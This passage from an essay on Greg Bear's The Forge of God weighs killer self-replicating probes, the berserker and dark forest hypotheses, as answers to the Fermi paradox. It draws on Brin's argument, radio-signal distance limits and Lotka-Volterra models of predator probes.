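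His proposed cap on the number of generations is harder to reconcile with exploring the galaxy. Crossing 100,000 light years in five-light-year hops takes 20,000 generations. A cap that high would hardly limit the number of probes, but a cap of 40 would keep them within 200 light years of home. Cancer cells also commonly escape the natural limit on cell division, and a mutated probe might escape its cap too.

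Bear's planet-eaters reliably do what the Killers designed them to do, without mutation or breakdown. Wiley lists the deliberate release of a malevolent probe as one way a galactic cancer could start, but sets it aside because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had it in mind. Good engineering is no protection against such a weapon, because error correction would preserve the instruction to kill as faithfully as any other, perhaps long after the makers had died or regretted it. The Killers' machines never turn on their makers, but Sagan and Newman's warning about suicide still comes true, because the survivors of one of their targets destroy the Killers.

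## Who cites the novels, and whether killer probes could explain the silence

### The citation record

Reviewers connected *The Forge of God* with the Fermi paradox as soon as it came out. In the Los Angeles Times of 20 September 1987, the physicist John Cramer wrote that every novel about alien contact has to explain why aliens neither visit nor write. He thought Bear's answer, that some civilisations send out machines to kill "developing rivals that come to their attention", resembled Benford's. He quoted a character who compares humans to foolish birds that have chirped in their tree for over a century and wondered why no other birds answered. The character's explanation is that the "galactic skies are full of hawks".

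Much of the novel's reputation as an answer to the Fermi paradox rests on that passage. It comes first in Goodreads' *The Forge of God Quotes*, and the astrophysicist Elizabeth Stanway quoted it in "The Dark Forest", a 2023 essay for the University of Warwick's *Cosmic Stories Blog*. Wikipedia also quotes it in an article that presents the novel as a forerunner of the dark forest hypothesis, but its article on the berserker hypothesis doesn't mention Bear. The SF Encyclopedia's "Berserkers" entry includes the novel and cross-references the Fermi paradox.

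The software engineer Ian Lance Taylor goes further in his blog post *Fermi Forge*. He expects it to become so easy to send machines across the galaxy that someone is bound to do it, and he thinks it astronomically unlikely that we are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. Something must therefore explain why we see no machines, and he can't think of a likelier explanation than Bear's. But he doesn't name the other explanations or say why he finds them less likely.

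Scientists have paid *The Forge of God* less attention. Ćirković cites fiction in *Fermi's Paradox*, and he discusses one explanation that comes largely from a novel, Karl Schroeder's *Permanence*. For killer probes, however, he names Saberhagen, Benford and Reynolds, not Bear. Bear's book is a familiar example of the berserker hypothesis among science fiction readers, but calling it the canonical novel overstates its standing. Saberhagen has a better claim, since the hypothesis is named after his machines.

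Bear believed in aliens. In the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (2007), he calls life beyond Earth "pretty much a given" and recalls lecturing about other worlds and intelligences at seventeen. Anyone who holds that view needs an answer to the Fermi paradox, but Bear didn't necessarily believe the one in his novel.

### Birds, hawks and hunters

The dark forest hypothesis proposes that many civilisations exist but stay silent for fear of being destroyed by others. Its name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares each civilisation to an armed hunter in a forest. The hunter can't know what a stranger intends, so the safest course is to shoot first. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford sums up the hypothesis as a galaxy where everyone is out there but hiding.

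Under the berserker hypothesis, Bear's hawks have eaten nearly all the other birds, so hardly any are left to answer. The dark forest hypothesis differs in that many birds are still alive but keep quiet, because any of the others might be a hawk. In that case, astronomers who listened for long enough might overhear a careless civilisation, while in a galaxy of berserkers they would be more likely to find wreckage or the machines.

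The novel has something of both. The planet-eaters are berserkers, but Bear's character adds that worlds which "don't know enough to keep quiet, get eaten", which implies that quiet ones survive. The Benefactors have survived, and they won't tell even their own recruits where they live. Bear anticipated the fear and silence of Liu's forest, but not the idea that everyone is a potential killer. His Benefactors take risks to rescue strangers, which would be foolish in Liu's forest.

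The dark forest hypothesis also has a problem, because a species won't hide from a danger it hasn't thought of. Humans broadcast for decades before many of them worried about who might be listening. If other young species do the same, hunters must destroy them quickly and in every part of the galaxy, or we would hear some of them. Self-replicating machines could be stationed that widely, so the dark forest hypothesis may need something like berserkers to explain the silence.

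### Why one launch would be enough

Brin set out the scientific case for killer probes in his 1983 paper "The Great Silence". In a passage that Felton (2022) quotes in *The Berserker Hypothesis*, he imagines that many civilisations send out self-replicating probes with messages of brotherhood. But for every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 sane species, there is a paranoid one whose probes, like Benford's, carry bombs and home in on radio signals. Brin wrote that this "need only happen once" for the result to become the galaxy's normal state, in which every new species dies shortly after discovering radio.

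Even the lowest of these rates makes a launch likely. If each of 10,000 civilisations has a one in 10,000 chance of being paranoid enough to launch killer probes, the chance of at least one launch is 63 per cent. Planets, life and intelligence could all be common, since the probes act only at the last stage.

According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's paper, Brin assumed that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Killer probes would be such a mechanism, so the berserker hypothesis meets the requirement of non-exclusivity. Nuclear war, by contrast, would have to destroy thousands of civilisations independently.

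Brin concluded that only two of the explanations he surveyed, deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", were wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusivity. In the second, expanding civilisations use up one planet after another and leave a wasteland behind. He found both "depressing to consider", a remark that Science Frontiers reprinted.

But the hypothesis does require some uniformity. Civilisations can differ, but the machines have to keep working for billions of years, find every new species in time and never lose a war. Still, copies of one design are more likely to behave alike than unrelated cultures are. Ćirković accepts in *Fermi's Paradox* that faulty machines might leave pockets of old civilisations untouched. In a rival explanation that also meets non-exclusivity, gamma-ray bursts or similar disasters set back evolution across much of the galaxy. He sees an advantage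 in this explanation because astronomers understand how that could happen.

### Why are we still here?

Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2013 that if killer probes can destroy civilisations elsewhere, they should very probably have reached Earth and destroyed us too, even if they reproduce slowly.

Ćirković reports calculations that put the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy at 6.4 billion years, 1.9 billion years more than Earth's. A typical civilisation could therefore have launched killer probes long before Earth had animals, and most estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy are far shorter than 1.9 billion years. Since the probes have had time to arrive, any defence of the berserker hypothesis has to explain why they have not attacked Earth.

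The probes can't have been looking for life as such. Earth has had life for at least 3.5 billion years, and for more than two billion its atmosphere has contained oxygen, which a good telescope could detect from another star. Brin points out that the planet had only simple microbes for two billion years, and that visitors would have changed its whole history just by being careless with their rubbish. Saberhagen's berserkers, which kill even microbes, would have sterilised it. Humans could only find themselves on a planet that such machines had missed, but machines that miss many planets don't explain the silence.

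Felton credits Brin with suggesting that the mass extinctions could be traces of earlier attacks, but the passage Felton quotes is about ecological holocaust. In it, settlers from another star ruin Earth at the end of the Cretaceous, about 65 million years ago, and their civilisation collapses. Brin called this idea "admittedly tenuous". An attack by killer probes would fit the evidence even less well, since small mammals survived and their descendants eventually developed radio.

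Suppose instead that the machines ignore plants and animals and destroy only technology. If they visited each star once every million years, a new civilisation would have half a million years on average before they arrived. In Hart's calculation, colonists need only 650,000 years to cross most of the galaxy. To stop a civilisation before it spread widely, the machines would have to visit much more often than once every million years, or stay close by and listen.

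### Machines that wait for radio

Bear's planet-eaters seem to listen for their targets. His characters blame the attack on humanity's noise, comparing humanity to the chirping birds and to an infant lost in the woods, whose crying ends up "drawing down the wolves", in another line collected by Goodreads. They are guessing, because the planet-eaters never explain why they attack. But the guess fits Gordon's theory that the machines eliminate potential competitors, and it makes the novel closer to Benford's version of the idea than to Saberhagen's.

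A radio trigger would explain why nothing came during the age of the dinosaurs, but it also limits where the machines could have been waiting. A signal has to travel out to them at the speed of light, *c*, and they have to travel back at their own speed, *v*. If the whole exchange takes *T* years, the greatest distance they can have started from, in light years, is

d = T / (1 + c/v)

Radio came into use around 1900, and the planet-eaters are here in 1996, so *T* is 96 years. The table also gives the limits for a machine arriving in 2026.

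| Speed of the machines | Greatest distance for arrival in 1996 | Greatest distance for arrival in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 48 light years | 63 light years |
| Half the speed of light | 32 light years | 42 light years |
| A tenth | 8.7 light years | 11.5 light years |
| A hundredth | 0.95 light years | 1.2 light years |

Only about half a dozen star systems were close enough for Bear's timetable if the machines travelled at a tenth of light speed, and none were at a hundredth, since the nearest star is more than four light years away. A machine a hundred light years away would have detected no signals from Earth by 1996, however fast it could travel.

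These limits are generous because they leave out the time the machines would need to prepare their weapons and are based on the assumption that the earliest radio signals escaped Earth. The upper atmosphere reflects most long-wave radio back to the ground, and the first strong signals to escape were probably the television broadcasts of the 1930s. Counting from 1936, the limits for 1996 shrink to 30 light years for machines travelling at the speed of light and 5.5 for machines travelling at a tenth of it. Only the Alpha Centauri system lies within 5.5 light years.

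The broadcasts also fade into the background noise about a light year from Earth. A large enough antenna could pick them up from further away, but at 30 light years they would be 900 times weaker than at one. The radar beams that astronomers bounce off other planets are far stronger, but they are narrow and began only around 1961. A machine that set out when it detected one, travelled at a tenth of light speed and arrived by 1996 would have had to start within 3.2 light years of Earth, and no star except the Sun is that close.

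Bear's planet-eaters must therefore be very fast or have been stationed very near. The Benefactors' ship in the sequel travels at almost the speed of light, so the planet-eaters may well do so too, and if they do, the dates are consistent.

The fact that nobody has attacked us is only weak evidence against the berserker hypothesis. It counts against machines that listen from the very nearest stars and respond at once, but the hypothesis also allows for slower responses. Suppose the machines travel at a tenth of light speed and take up to 1,000 years to reach a new civilisation, including the time its signals take to reach them. Each listening post could then cover everything within 91 light years. If the galaxy's disc is 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, about 2.5 million posts would cover it, or somewhat more because their ranges would have to overlap. Self-replicating probes could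 easily produce that many, and we have been sending out detectable signals for too short a time to know whether we live within range of one.

A slow response could give the target time to spread. If the attack took 1,000 years to arrive, a civilisation with ships as fast as the machines could settle dozens of nearby stars first. The posts therefore have to be far enough away that nothing has reached Earth yet, but near enough that their victims can't escape. At a tenth of light speed, that puts them roughly ten to a hundred light years away. Each further century without an attack raises the lower limit by about nine light years. The reply to Sandberg and Armstrong therefore works for now, but it depends on a convenient choice of trigger and distance.

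### Probes that eat probes

The best-developed mathematical models of hostile probes concern probes that prey on other probes rather than on civilizations. Some astronomers have suggested that a copying error might lead certain probes to treat the others as raw material, since taking apart a finished machine could be easier than mining an asteroid. They might then consume so many probes that we never see any. Forgan (2019) tested this idea in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, using the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits.

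For each star, let *R* be the number of prey probes and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands. Then

dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP − O_R + I_R

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P − O_P + I_P

The prey reproduce at a rate *b_R*, which slows as their number approaches *K*, the most the star system can support. Predators catch them at a rate that depends on *d_R* and on how often predators and prey meet. The predators reproduce by eating prey, at a rate set by *b_P*, and break down at a rate *d_P*. The *O* and *I* terms represent the probes that leave for other stars and those that arrive from them.

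With a single star and no limit on resources, the two populations rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years. The prey multiply, the predators multiply by eating them, and then the predators run short of food and die off, which lets the prey recover. When Forgan set *K* at 20,000 probes, the swings died down and the numbers became steady. Setting both rates of change to zero shows where they settle:

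R = d_P/b_P and P = (b_R/d_R)(1 − R/K)

With his values (*b_R* = 0.6, *d_R* = 1.333, *b_P* = *d_P* = 1), that is 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. The predators eliminate 95 per cent of the prey the system could support, but well over a thousand probes remain.

Forgan then linked 500 stars into a network, placed probes at one of them and let both predators and prey spread. When probes moved between stars fairly often, the whole network soon settled into much the same balance. When they moved very rarely, this took 200 to 400 million years. Varying the prey's growth rate or the available resources from star to star kept the numbers fluctuating, but large populations of prey survived in every run. He concluded that predators are "weak at best" as an answer to the paradox.

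The runs in the paper vary the prey's growth, resources and movement, but not the predation rates *b_P* and *d_R*. In the formulas above, much larger values of both would leave very few probes of either kind, so Forgan's simulations don't rule out a thinly populated galaxy as firmly as his conclusion suggests.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, largely close this gap. They start from the standard equations, with *x* for the prey and *y* for the predators:

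dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here *α* is the prey's growth rate, *β* their losses to predators, *δ* the predators' gain from eating them and *γ* the predators' death rate. Foxes in this model starve without rabbits, but a mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids as its ancestors did. Chen and his colleagues therefore add a term *Ay* for growth from mining and a term *Bx* for prey that mutate into predators:

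dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

They assume that *α* is greater than *B* and *A* greater than *γ*, so each kind can grow on its own. The cycles then disappear. The prey decline whenever the predators exceed (*α* − *B*)/*β*, and eventually die out. The predators then grow exponentially, following dy/dt = (*A* − *γ*)*y*. In the paper's example they grow at a rate of 0.75, compared with 1 for the original probes if no mutation had occurred. The galaxy still fills with probes, but slightly later and with predators instead of the original kind.

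This model doesn't include distance, so the prey can't escape by moving away. Wiley argues that in reality the predators could never catch them all, because the original probes spread outwards at full speed, while the predators start later, from inside the expanding region, and have to stop to reproduce. His argument assumes infinite space, and in a real galaxy the prey would eventually run out of new stars. But whether the prey escape or the predators replace them, there would still be plenty of probes for us to see.

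None of this tests the berserker hypothesis, because the equations don't include civilisations. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* calls the mutated probes berserkers, and its headline suggests they are why we see no probes, although Forgan told the site that the number of probes "can stay very high, even with predators present".

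The models are more relevant to Bear's Benefactors, if we treat the planet-eaters as prey and the machines that hunt them as predators. Hunters that depended entirely on planet-eaters for material might never destroy them all, because they would run short of material as planet-eaters became rare. Hunters that could mine for themselves might succeed, but unless they were programmed to stop, they would then fill the galaxy, and we would have to explain why we don't see them either.

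Killer probes and civilisations would need a different model, because the machines don't feed on their victims. Suppose that new civilisations arise at a rate *s* and that each lasts an average time *τ* before the machines destroy it. The average number alive at any moment is

N = sτ

If 10,000 civilisations have arisen over ten billion years, *s* is one per million years. With a *τ* of 1,000 years, *N* is 0.001, so the galaxy would almost always be empty of civilisations. Even with a million civilisations, *N* would be only 0.1. Unlike foxes, which become scarce when they have eaten the rabbits, these machines would still be there when the next civilisation appeared, so the silence could last indefinitely. It would end if one civilisation spread to too many stars for the machines to keep up.
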